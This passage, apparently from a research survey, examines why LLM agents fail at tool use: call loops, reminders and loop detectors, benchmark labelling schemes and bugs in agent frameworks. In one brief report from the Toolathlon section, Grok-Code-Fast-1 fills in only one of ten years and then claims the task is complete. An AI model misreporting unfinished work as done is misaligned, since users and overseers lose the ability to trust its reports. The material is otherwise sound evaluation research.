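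| Model | Database (GrailQA), one call at a time | Database, whole plan | Wikipedia, one call at a time | Wikipedia, whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 29.3 | 1.9 | 45.5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.0 | 0.3 | 39.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The large difference comes mostly from Gemini-3-Flash, and from GPT-5-mini on Wikipedia questions. The other two models rarely repeated calls, whether they worked one step at a time or with a whole plan. When the Wikipedia search used only the best-matching result instead of ten, Gemini-3-Flash repeated calls on 66.9% of questions when working one step at a time and on 13.9% with a whole plan.

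Otani and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an agent revising a whole plan has to think about how to reach the answer, whereas an agent choosing one call can simply try again. The agents wrote their plans in a custom JSON format instead of using native function calling, so the high rates may not carry over to ordinary harnesses.

Repeating calls did not always reduce accuracy much. On database questions, Gemini-3-Flash answered 69.1% correctly when it made one call at a time and 84.5% when it wrote a whole plan. On Wikipedia questions, where it repeated calls even more, the gap was only 2.6 points. Whole plans used far fewer input tokens in nearly all settings, which makes them attractive for well-defined questions. They would suit debugging less well, because a programmer often can't choose the next step before seeing the last result.

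### Reminders change behaviour more than results

Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, tested whether reminders during a run could help. Their program, ToolPulse, monitors an agent's calls and intervenes when it detects one of five patterns, including three identical calls in a row, a repeated error with no attempt to fix the cause, and a long stretch of very similar steps.

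They ran SWE-agent with three models on 90 bug-fixing tasks in Python, C++ and Java, once without help and once with each of four kinds of help, for a total of 1,350 trajectories. The help ranged from simply pointing out the problem to having a second model suggest what to do.

Agents often changed course after an alert. Another model judged the responses to alerts about the longer patterns, and found a real correction after 100 of 110 justified alerts about repeated errors and 699 of 1,134 about similar steps. Identical calls were harder to prevent. The repetition stopped immediately after 80 of 164 alerts, but in 60 of these cases the agent later began repeating itself again.

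Across the 270 combinations of model and task, the agents fixed 101 bugs without help and between 99 and 105 with it. Each combination ran only once per condition, so differences this small could easily be chance. Correcting the sequence of calls does not help much if the agent has misunderstood the bug.

It is also unclear how many of the corrections the reminders caused, because agents sometimes recover without help. In a pilot study without reminders, one model made two identical calls in a row on three occasions, and its next call was different each time. With reminders, it switched immediately after 58% to 89% of such pairs. There were too few cases to show that reminders did harm, but because of these results the researchers decided to wait for a third identical call before intervening.

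The judge considered 700 of the 1,841 alerts about similar steps unjustified. In one pilot task, an agent without reminders installed a missing package, while an agent with reminders first tried to write code that avoided the package and installed it only after further failures. Corrections followed short reminders more often (68% of eligible alerts) than they followed the second model's advice (56%), so there is little reason to use the more elaborate version.

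### What loop detectors and step limits can do

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual protections against loops: a step limit, a check for identical calls, and a check on whether the agent's state has changed. Under its formal definition, any call that occurs twice within a recent window counts as a loop. That is too strict for many agents, since a coding agent should rerun the same tests after each edit, and it is often right to retry a call after a temporary fault.

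A detector can avoid some false alarms by comparing the results as well as the calls. Chen and colleagues count a repeat only if the same call returns the same result, so rerunning a test doesn't count if its outcome has changed. A detector could also allow two or three attempts when the error looks temporary.

Repetition is a warning sign, but it does not always mean that a run will fail. In three sets of tasks in *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), 24 of the 159 runs with repeated steps succeeded. The paper's system treats repetition as a sign that the agent needs help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that three or more identical calls in a row often came shortly before an agent gave up. One agent repeated its call to the tool for giving up, so the harness may have been at fault in that case.

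A simple prompt can stop some loops. The open model in *RADAgent* (2026), a system for genetic analysis, often failed to recognise that it had finished and repeated its last call. When the harness detected the repetition and prompted the model to write a summary, the loop stopped in 12 of 14 cases. The other two loops continued until they reached the call limit.

Blocking repeated calls is less effective when the agent has no alternative to try. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. With the blocker, Qwen3-8B proposed an already completed call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without it, and solved about the same share of tasks.

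Training worked better. Whenever a model repeated a call and later moved on, the researchers trained it to prefer the later action over repeating the call in the same situation. For Qwen3-8B, the share of tasks with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average number of steps fell by about two thirds, but the share of tasks solved rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For Qwen3-32B, the share solved rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

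Across six Qwen and Gemini models, 59.5% of runs with loops failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without. Hard tasks probably cause both the loops and many of the failures, so removing a loop won't necessarily make the run succeed. In the smaller model, the main benefit of removing loops was a lower cost.

A step limit likewise limits how long a loop can run, but it also cuts off slow agents that are still making progress. Some harnesses don't have one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) found agent projects that retry without any limit. A detector could have ended Ana's run after the third identical error and saved six calls, but her agent needed new information to finish the task, such as the full path that the tool had tried or a list of the files in the folder.

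## Labelled records of agent runs

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the fault, for example by breaking a call or rewording a prompt. They can also let agents work undisturbed, then read the trajectories (the full records of messages, calls and results) and label what went wrong. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but the results depend on the judgment of the person labelling.

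### How labelling works

Labellers either start with a fixed list of categories or build one as they read. They also have to choose which error to record, and Ana's first run shows how much that choice matters. The agent left off a brace, then used a wrong path, then repeated the same call eight times. A labeller who records the first error would file the run under malformed output, and one who records the last would file it under loops. A third, looking for the error that made the run fail, would probably choose the wrong path.

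All three labels describe the record correctly, but none proves a cause. The brace error did little harm because the agent corrected it in the next step. The loop used up the remaining steps, but stopping it would not have given the agent the right path. To establish the cause, someone would have to change one thing, such as the starting folder, and run the task again several times.

Researchers check labels by giving the same runs to two or more labellers. The share of matching labels can mislead when one label is very common. If two people each mark a random 5% of runs as faulty, they will agree on 90.5% of runs by luck (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

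```text
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A high value means that the labellers apply the categories in the same way, but the categories could still be wrong. For example, two people could always agree that Ana's run was a "model error" and both overlook the folder she started it from.

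### 900 runs read by hand

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) reports on 900 runs of three open models. The company Kamiwaza AI had run each model about 240 times on each of its office-style tasks, and Roig randomly sampled 30 runs per model for each of ten tasks. The agents had 29 tools and at most 20 turns, with one call per turn.

The researchers first tried using other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, to label the runs. These models described plausible patterns and cited specific runs, but their findings were not always confirmed when checked. The researchers then read all 900 runs themselves and developed the categories as they read. The main text gives no figure for agreement between readers.

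The table shows how many runs succeeded.

| Task | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating folders and files | 58 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Copying lines from a long text | 48 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Calculating from spreadsheets | 3 of 90 | 45 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Querying a database | 37 of 90 | 60 of 90 | 64 of 90 |

One of Granite's two failures in the first row is nearly the same as Ana's case. The task was to create two empty files in a new folder, and Granite succeeded in 29 of 30 runs. In the other run, it left off the last closing brace of its first call. The harness returned an error, and Granite used its 19 remaining turns without adding the brace. Sometimes it sent the same text again. About halfway through, it switched to a different tool and left the brace off that call too.

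The harness may have made recovery harder. Its error message didn't mention braces but included the instruction to "escape necessary characters". Granite tried this, although escaping was not the problem. Code that balances braces, like the code Auto-GPT had in 2023, would probably have prevented the failure.

One failure in 30 runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. It is also little evidence of how well Granite recovers from errors, because most of the successful runs contained none. In one of the line-copying tasks, where more of its calls were faulty, Granite recovered in two runs and failed to recover in six.

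Roig sorts the failures into four types:

- The agent guesses instead of checking, for example by inventing the name of a database table.
- It substitutes something similar for a missing item. When a company was not in the database, DeepSeek sometimes reported figures for one with a similar name.
- It uses irrelevant data because the data is there.
- Its calls or its text break down under "cognitive load".

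The Granite run belongs to the fourth type, but load is a poor explanation for it because the task was one of the easiest and the first prompt was typically under 3,000 tokens long. Here the label implies a cause that the record doesn't support.

The types also overlap. Llama failed 28 of 30 runs of the hardest spreadsheet task. In 14 of them it ended up repeating text endlessly, in 12 it filtered orders by their number instead of their value, and some runs did both. In another task, Llama called a tool to get the current folder, and the tool returned the harness's own folder. Llama then started building the files there, although the instructions gave the full path to a different folder.

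An earlier experiment with the same benchmark tested a remedy for guessing and substitution. DeepSeek solved 52.9% of runs of a database task with six questions. When the prompt told it to examine the database's structure first and to answer 0 if a company was missing, it solved 87.5%. Each figure comes from eight batches of 30 runs. This comparison is much better evidence of a cause than the labels alone, though it can't separate the effects of the two instructions.

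Roig concludes that the ability to recover from errors predicts success better than getting things right the first time. This is plausible, but the evidence is a table that rates three models in words such as "low" and "very high". Recovery and success are also linked partly by definition, since a run with a serious error can succeed only if the agent recovers.

The harness contributed to some of the errors. It rejected any turn with more than one call, but a software update had accidentally removed this rule from the system prompt. Llama usually tried several calls at once and took a turn or two to learn the rule from the error message. Granite's failures to recover in the line-copying task also included this error. "Failed to recover" is still an accurate label for those runs, even though the prompt did not state the rule that the agent broke.

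### Four kinds of irrational call

A tool call can be readable and still make no sense given the information the model has. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) uses four labels to define such irrational behaviour more precisely. The examples are invented.

| Label | Meaning | Example with Ana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool skipped | The task needs a tool and the model makes no valid call | It reports the timeout from memory without opening the file |
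| Result ignored | The model calls the tool but does not use what it returns | The file says 30, and the agent reports 60 |
| Output invented | The model adds details that the tool did not return | It names the person who last changed the setting |
| Unnecessary call | The model calls a tool for a question that needs none | Ana asks what a timeout is, and it searches her files |

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from what the model probably remembers. For example, the tool may return a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggests about $180, so a model that answers $180 has ignored the result. The other 250 are general questions, and the model has the same tools available.

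Soni tested 19 models, and the table shows the best one and five others. The first four columns of figures are percentages of the tasks that need a tool, and the last is a percentage of the general questions.

| Model | Clean use | Skipped | Ignored | Invented | Unnecessary call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
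| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Skipping was the most common failure on tool tasks for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The label also covers refusals and tool calls that the model wrote as ordinary text, which the harness never ran. The two judge models were also told to use it when an agent called a different tool from the expected one.

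The harness may therefore have caused some of the skipped calls. Soni left three further models out of the main results for similar reasons. Two made no valid calls on tasks that needed a tool, yet their answers sometimes cited a tool and gave plausible values. The parser may have missed the calls from one of these two, Mistral-7B. The third model produced unreadable output because of a mismatch in the chat template or in the code that turns tokens back into text.

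The two Llama models called tools for most of the general questions, while Qwen2.5-72B never did. Soni attributes the difference to model family and training, since Llama-3.1-70B is about the same size as Qwen2.5-72B. This fits Woo and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B almost never stopped calling tools after an unrecoverable error. The families' different chat templates might also contribute, but the benchmark did not test their effect separately.

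A set of fixed rules and two language models each labelled every run, and the majority decided the label, with no human labellers. Kappa across the three was 0.69 overall but only 0.23 for unnecessary calls, where raw agreement was 95%. Most models made hardly any such calls, so the labellers would have agreed on nearly all runs by chance.

The choice of labeller also changed the scores. The average rate of clean use was 71% by the rules alone and 75% by majority vote, largely because the rules can reject a correct answer that paraphrases the tool's result. This four-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

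Ignoring a result is clearly wrong in this benchmark because the system prompt told the models to treat tool results as true. In ordinary use, an agent may be right to doubt an implausible share price. Excluding the two Llama models, the median model ignored 12.2% of results in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, as counted by the rules. Soni suggests the difference arises because models have stronger expectations about prices and company values, though the domains also differ in how easy the planted values are to spot.

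### Tool errors and failed tasks

Tool errors are much easier to count than irrational calls because the error messages are in the record, but they are a poor guide to whether the task succeeds. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), also known as Toolathlon, tested agents on 108 long tasks across 32 applications, such as email, online shops and databases. The best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks.

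Every model caused errors when running tools, for instance by passing wrong arguments or requesting things that did not exist. Models with more of these errors did not have significantly lower success rates. Li and colleagues suggest that error messages can help by showing the model how a tool works. Calls to tools that the model had made up seemed more harmful, and the leading models made few such calls.

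Within most models, however, runs with tool errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the gap was largest for GPT-5. The errors may have caused some of those failures, but, as with loops, task difficulty probably explains part of the gap. Comparing runs on the same task would help separate the two explanations.

The harness also affects how much an error matters. Li and colleagues built theirs on OpenAI's Agents SDK, and the version they used ended the run by default when a model called a missing tool or a tool returned an error. They changed this so that the model received the error and could continue. With the default setting, labellers might have concluded that tool errors were the main cause of failure.

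Many failures involved no tool error. Grok-Code-Fast-1 had to fill in one sheet of music charts for each year of the 1940s. After 66 turns it had finished only 1940, but it wrote that the same steps would work for the other years and that the task was complete. Claude Sonnet 4 had to copy tasks from a software project into a table, and entered 91 rows instead of 116.

An agent that makes more tool calls does not necessarily solve more problems. In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 259 science problems and access to 1,780 specialised tools. Qwen3-VL-8B made an average of 16.55 calls and solved 23.4% of the problems, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and solved 41.3%. Shen and colleagues found that weaker models often called similar tools repeatedly without getting new information.

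The relationship is weaker than it looks from this pair. Across all 19 models, the correlation between calls and success was −0.18, so the number of calls accounts for only about 3% of the variation in success. With so few models, a correlation that weak could easily be chance. GPT-5 also needed tools less, since it solved 32.3% of the problems without any, compared with 18.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Records of what happened after an error are more informative. Shen and colleagues examined 6,617 errors and found that the median model responded to only 32.9% of them. It adjusted the faulty parameters in 6.6% of cases and successfully changed its approach in 15.3%. The median "loop escape" rate (one minus the rate of identical repetition) was 35.7%, which implies identical repetition in about 64% of the cases counted.

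Recovery also varied over the course of a run. Claude Sonnet 4 followed a mistake with a correct action 57% of the time at steps six and seven, 9% at steps eight and nine, and 63% at steps ten to twelve. Shen and colleagues interpret this as a difficult phase that strong models get through. But runs on easy problems end early, so the later steps come from a different set of problems, which may partly explain the pattern.

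A training experiment provides better evidence that recovery matters. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on records of tool use that included failed calls followed by corrections, and its success rate rose from 23.4% to 30.1%. A version trained only on records without errors reached 26.6%.

### Actions that the harness never ran

In the record of a run, a harness fault can look like a bad decision by the model. *Multi-SWE-bench* (Zan, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents on repairing real software, describes two such runs, on issues from the Python projects Astropy and Django. In each, the model wrote several valid actions in one turn, but the harness ran only the last, so the agent submitted its work too early.

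Suppose Ana's agent writes an edit and a finish command in the same reply, and the harness runs only the finish command. The run ends with the file unchanged. A labeller who sees only the executed actions would conclude that the agent gave up without trying. The model's raw output shows that the agent did try to edit the file, which is a good reason to keep that output in the record.

Roig's harness also allowed only one action per turn, but it returned an error when a model exceeded the limit, and Llama adapted. In the two examples that Zan and colleagues describe, the model could not adapt because the run had already ended. They give only these two examples, so it is unclear how many other runs the fault affected.

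Other runs in the same study ended because the agent had used all 50 of its turns, sometimes without submitting anything. "Ran out of turns" accurately describes how these runs ended, but the agent might have been in a loop or making slow progress on a large repair.

### Comparing the categories

These studies classify the same behaviour differently. The 27-paper synthesis by Albayaydh and colleagues includes ToolScan (2024), which lists seven types of tool error: too few calls, repeated calls, invented tools, invalid formatting, and wrong argument names, values or types. The next table shows where four common failures would go in three of the schemes.

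| Failure | Roig | Soni | ToolScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parser can't read the call | Breakdown under load | Tool skipped | Invalid formatting |
| The agent repeats a failed call | Breakdown under load | No label | Repeated call |
| An argument has the wrong value | Guess or substitution | No label | Wrong value |
| The answer ignores the tool's result | No separate type | Result ignored | No label |

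Soni's benchmark allows only one round of tool use, so it can't contain a loop. ToolScan's error types describe the model's calls but not what it does with the results. A low count in either scheme may just mean that the scheme can't record that failure.

Albayaydh and colleagues collected more than 60 named categories and merged them into six groups: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and flawed measurement. They treat the overlap between independently built schemes as evidence that the groups are sound. But some of the merging is questionable. For example, they combine invented tool names with wrong numbers of calls, although a model can call a real tool too many times.

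They also match one category of MAST, a scheme for systems in which several agents work together, to their group for flawed measurement. That category covers agents that accept bad work or stop too early, while flawed measurement covers benchmarks with leaked answers or weak tests. Both involve checking, but fixing the benchmark would not stop an agent from accepting bad work.

Cemri and colleagues (2025) built MAST, a scheme of 14 kinds of failure in three categories, from more than 200 tasks in seven multi-agent frameworks. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, the labellers reached a kappa of 0.88, which is very high agreement for this kind of work. About 42% of failures came from the specification or design of the system, such as vague roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from agents misunderstanding each other or failing to pass on information, and the remaining 21% came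 from poor checking or stopping at the wrong time.

These figures are shares of failures, so the share due to one cause can change even if the number of failures from that cause does not. Suppose an agent fails 40 runs out of 100, 20 because of malformed output and 20 because of bad planning. If a better parser eliminates the malformed-output failures, planning errors rise from 50% to 100% of failures, although there are still 20 of them.

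The shares also don't measure how common a failure is in ordinary work. Shen and colleagues discarded problems that four leading models solved more than half the time on average, and Soni designed tasks to encourage models to ignore results. These choices make failures easier to study but also more frequent. Estimating ordinary failure rates requires labelling a representative sample of live traffic.

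### Whether agents are repeating themselves less

Newer models seem to recover from errors better, which should mean fewer loops. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes human experts. In 2025 it reported that the length of tasks models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Albayaydh and colleagues write that METR attributes this growth mainly to better reliability and recovery from errors, and less to better reasoning or tool use alone.

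Roig's benchmark compares two versions of one model, DeepSeek V3 and V3.1. They have the same architecture, but V3.1 received further training for work as an agent. V3.1 scored 92.2% on the full benchmark, while V3 scored 59.4%. Roig credits reinforcement learning that taught V3.1 to check its work and recover from errors, but acknowledges that companies keep their training methods secret, so outsiders can't confirm which part of the training helped. The researchers read only V3.1's runs, so we can't tell from the scores whether V3 repeated itself more.

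Repetition remained a problem in long runs. In one 2025 benchmark that Albayaydh and colleagues cite, programming agents increasingly reread files and repeated failed calls as their conversations grew. In another, web agents succeeded 40% to 50% of the time on short versions of a task, but less than 10% of the time when the same task came after a long history. This was mainly because they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops.

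These findings are compatible with METR's. If newer agents can work for longer before they start to loop, they will complete more tasks of a given length but still loop on the longest ones. Testing this would require running old and new models on the same tasks and having labellers apply the same categories to every run without knowing which model produced it.

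## Bug reports and source code of agent frameworks

Labellers often can't tell from the record of a run whether a fault lies in the model or in the harness. Bug reports are better evidence of where the fault lies, because whoever fixes the bug has to find the faulty code. The main open-source frameworks publish their bug reports on GitHub, along with the code changes that resolved them.

### 409 repaired bugs

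Zhang and colleagues collected bug reports from LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents up to August 2025. They kept a report only if a code change had fixed a bug in the framework's core. LangChain had far more candidates than the others, so they randomly sampled 100 of its 419. They read 501 reports in total, of which 409 qualified. Two researchers labelled the bugs independently in batches. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.68 in the first round and above 0.89 in every later round.

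Most of the bugs had causes common to all kinds of software. General programming mistakes caused 52%, and the most common of these was failing to handle a particular situation. Wrong or outdated documentation caused 12%, and missing or incompatible software another 11%. Only 22% had causes specific to agents. These include 48 bugs in the exchange with the model. In 25 of them, the framework sent a request that the model's service could not handle properly, and in 19, less than 5% of the repaired bugs, it failed to read or assemble the reply.

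This result partly reflects how the study selected defects. It includes only defects that exist regardless of the model's abilities, so it excludes failures such as a model ignoring a clear error message. The study shows what goes wrong in framework code, but not what share of all agent failures comes from that code.

Zhang and colleagues also divided the frameworks into five layers and checked whether each repair came with a test.

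| Layer | What it contains | Share of bugs | Repairs with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Connections to models, prompts, output parsers | 25% | 47% |
| Orchestration | Planning, order of steps, stopping | 20% | 66% |
| Action | Tools and code execution | 15% | 61% |
| Knowledge | Memory, stored data, search | 14% | 45% |
| Infrastructure | Running the agents, messages between them, logs | 13% | 31% |

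The remaining 13% were in the documentation. Zhang and colleagues call the Intelligence layer's test rate disproportionately low. It is lower than the rates for Orchestration and Action, but two other layers had even lower rates, and the average for all code repairs was 51%. Missing tests still matter because a later change can bring the same bug back unnoticed. This layer is hard to test because a real model answers differently each time, but a developer can save the reply that caused the bug and feed it to the parser in every future test.

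### What some of the bugs looked like

In SmolAgents, a manager agent could pass work to other agents by calling them like tools. The framework's prompt listed `request` as the only argument, but the real name was `task`, so a model that followed the prompt exactly wrote a malformed call. The fix was to change the prompt. Anyone labelling these runs would have recorded the wrong argument name as the model's error.

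A LangChain bug produced something very close to Ana's missing brace. Many services send a tool call in pieces while the model is still writing it, and the framework has to join them. With the model Qwen3, the pieces could look like this (simplified):

```text
piece 1:  name "search"   id "1"    index 1   arguments  {"query":
piece 2:  no name         no id     index 0   arguments   "test"}
```

LangChain did not recognise that pieces with inconsistent index numbers belonged to the same tool call. The first piece alone is a JSON object that breaks off in the middle, as if the model had stopped too early, but the full call is valid. The fix attaches a piece without a name or an id to the call before it. The inconsistent index numbers may have come from the software that serves the model, in which case the problem began there rather than in the model or LangChain.

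Other bugs gave no sign. One LangChain user set `num_gpu=4` to have graphics cards turn texts into embeddings, the lists of numbers that a program uses to search by meaning. LangChain ignored the setting and ran everything on the ordinary processor. Ignored settings made up 3% of the bugs. This one only slowed the work, but if a framework ignored a step limit, its users might not notice until an agent got stuck.

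A framework can also cause behaviour that resembles a loop. SmolAgents stored an agent's plan as an assistant message, and some models then kept planning instead of acting. The fix added a user message, "Execute the plan." Woo and colleagues similarly found that some models respond correctly to an error only when a new user message follows it.

Switching to another framework may not help much. Zhang and colleagues looked for 35 of the bugs in the latest versions of the other frameworks and found a duplicate or close relative of 16. They chose many of the 35 because the bugs involved features that all frameworks share, so the proportion for bugs in general is probably lower.

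### Why bug studies disagree about crashes

*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) examines the problems of people who build agents with these frameworks. It covers 1,268 labelled posts and pieces of code from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face's forums, but excludes the frameworks' own repositories. It uses the Hugging Face posts only to evaluate an automatic labeller. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,669 bug reports, fixed or unfixed, from five frameworks, along with 809 requests for new or better features. Its shares of causes and symptoms come from a sample of 250 reports for each of four frameworks.

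| | Zhang and colleagues | Islam and colleagues (Stack Overflow) | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Repairs to framework code | Problems of people building agents | Bug reports to frameworks |
| Crashes | 54% | 61% | 5.5% |
| Misuse by the developer | 2.7% | 14.5% | 13.6% |
| Trouble reading the model's output | 4.6% | 3.6% | 9.4% |

The studies report different shares of crashes mostly because they define crashes differently. Zhang and colleagues count any exception that appears as an error message. Zhu and colleagues count only cases where a program fails to start, stops unexpectedly or can no longer do its main job. They put 76% of reports under "incorrect functionality", which covers any gap between expected and actual behaviour. If a parser rejects a reply and the program carries on with an error message, Zhang and colleagues would count the bug as a crash, while Zhu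 and colleagues would count it as incorrect functionality. Because that category can include failures with a visible error, the low share of crashes is weak evidence for Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that agent frameworks often fail silently, though the conclusion may be true.

Studies of repaired bugs will tend to overrepresent crashes, because a crash with a clear error message is easier to reproduce and repair than a subtly wrong answer.

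The figures for misuse differ because each study has its own definition of a bug. A developer's misuse of a framework seldom leads to a fix in the framework, so Zhang and colleagues saw hardly any such cases. Zhu and colleagues count misuse as a framework problem if it stops the framework from working as intended. Islam and colleagues set out to study mistakes in the agents themselves.

In all three, trouble with reading a model's output accounts for a minority of the bugs, and ordinary causes such as faulty logic, settings and incompatible versions are far more common. On Stack Overflow, for example, logic errors made up 23% of the bugs and wrong configuration 18%. Two other collections show a similar pattern. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) covers more than 3,800 bugs in the programming agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and attributes 37% of them to errors in interfaces,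 integration or configuration. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Rehman, Kashif and colleagues examined 944 reports from 21 projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI and SmolAgents, and found that problems with workflow, tool integration and memory were the most frequent causes.

Of the feature requests in Zhu and colleagues' collection, 16% asked for support for more models or better compatibility with them, and 9% asked for output that is easier to parse and check.

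These percentages are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many runs went well for each report, and popular frameworks attract the most reports. The age of the material also matters, because Stack Overflow posts about agent bugs peaked in 2023, when most of the frameworks were new. Islam and colleagues suggest that developers may since have turned to chatbots for help.

### Bugs that need a particular reply

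Some bugs appear only when the model writes something specific and the harness handles it badly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for these bugs in Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI for *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*. They began with 3,037 well-discussed bug reports whose reproduction steps included a model call. Only 255 of these (8.4%) depended on what the model replied.

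This is the most direct evidence in these studies that ordinary software faults matter, since more than nine in ten reports concerned something else, such as a broken network connection. But users choose which problems to report. If an agent misunderstands a task, the user may rephrase the request and file a bug report only for what looks like a software fault.

The same mistake by a model led to different symptoms in different harnesses, so whether a bad argument counts as a crash or a loop failure depends partly on the harness. When the model called a real tool with an unexpected value, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 reports, because its code tended to pass the exception on. CrewAI showed the user a raw error in 5 of 7 reports. Gemini CLI usually returned the error to the model for another attempt, and 13 of its 29 reports describe a loop. In one of them, the agent used an editing tool much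 like Ana's, but the text it tried to replace did not match the file exactly. It kept rereading the file and making the same kind of mistake until it reached the limit or the user stopped it.

Silent errors were the largest group, with 108 of the 255 reports. In one case, Codex summarized a long conversation but left out its own edits. The agent then made a new plan as if it had just started.

Users and developers sometimes disagreed about where to fix such bugs. After Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file, the user proposed that the harness check the file's version before each edit. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level." Such open disagreement was rare, appearing in 19 of 255 reports. Developers adopted a change to the harness in 62 reports, blamed the model in 39, and reached no clear decision in the other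 154. The adopted changes mostly dealt with bad arguments and unreadable output, which a harness can check against a rule. When a model had ignored its instructions, developers blamed the model twice as often as they changed the harness.

### Loops that nothing stops

Bug reports cover only faults that somebody noticed. A program can also search source code for faults before they do any harm. *When Agents Do Not Stop* describes such a search for "infinite agentic loops". Every agent runs in a loop, but in an infinite agentic loop, some path through the program can trigger model calls, tool calls or other agents again and again, with no effective limit to stop it.

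The open-source project bisheng contains an example in the code that connects it to models from the company Moonshot. Simplified, it looks like this:

```python
finish_reason = None
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    reply = call_model(messages)
    finish_reason = reply.finish_reason
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
            messages.append(reply)
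            messages.append(tool_message(call))
        else:
            break
return reply
```

The service returns a `finish_reason` with every reply, and the value "tool_calls" means that the model stopped to use a tool. As long as the model outputs web search calls, the code adds each one to the history and calls the model again. The code sets no maximum number of searches and no time limit, so the loop runs until the model gives a reply without one of these calls.

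The `break` does not help, because it exits only the inner loop. If the model's first request is for any other tool, the code adds nothing to the history and calls the model again with the same input. With a decoder that always picks the most probable token, the model would then repeat that request forever.

### When a step limit is not enough

Most frameworks have a setting that limits how many steps an agent can take. It is called `max_iterations` in LangChain, `max_iter` in CrewAI, `max_turns` in the OpenAI Agents SDK and the recursion limit in LangGraph. Developers can switch the limit off, set it too high or put it in the wrong place.

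Suppose an agent may take ten steps, and a second program checks its answer and restarts it if the answer is poor. The limit covers only the inner loop, so each restart allows ten more steps, and nothing limits the number of restarts. The scanner in *When Agents Do Not Stop* therefore checks whether a limit covers the path that repeats, not just whether the code contains one.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, put numbers on a similar case. In their system, a step that fails can send work back to an earlier step that had already finished, which also restores the number of attempts each step has left. If every step has its own allowance for such repairs, two steps can send work back to each other for ever. If the whole run shares one allowance of R repairs, and step i may make mᵢ attempts, then under their conditions the run must end:

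```text
total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m1 + m2 + ... + mn)
```

With two steps of three attempts each and two repairs for the whole run, a developer can calculate before starting the agent that it will make at most 3 × 6 = 18 attempts. The formula doesn't account for money, so an attempt that makes many model calls needs its own limit.

Malformed output can also start an endless loop. In LiteRAG, the agent prompts a model for a plan and tries to parse it. If parsing fails, the code discards the error and prompts the model again, with no limit on retries. Similarly, when a reply is empty or malformed, an assistant that NVIDIA published as a template for developers adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again. Retrying after a malformed reply is sensible, but without a limit, the loop never ends if the model can't produce the format at all.

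### 68 loops in 6,549 projects

The scanner reads Python code without running it. It translates each project into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, growing histories and limits, including connections that a framework makes implicitly. Then it looks for cycles that reach a costly action and checks whether a limit covers them. It found 340 candidates in 6,549 agent projects on GitHub. GPT-5.5 discarded those that looked harmless, which left 74 findings. Two researchers examined these and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The other six were false alarms in which the scanner had missed an existing limit, such as a framework default.

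The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those scanned, but the true share is probably higher. Given the same 340 candidates, the filter kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops in two repeat runs, and between 41 and 54 when run with other models. The researchers also used two simpler AI-based methods to look for loops the scanner had missed, and confirmed seven. They searched only the 264 projects that already had a candidate, so the number missed in the other 6,285 is unknown.

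The count is also weak evidence of how often agents loop in practice. A missing limit makes an endless run possible, but a model that behaves well may never trigger one. Most repetition caused by the model itself happens under a working limit and so falls outside the definition. Ana's agent stopped after ten steps, so the scanner would not have flagged her harness. The count may be low partly because frameworks set default limits, which the scanner accepts as protection.

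### Running up someone else's bill

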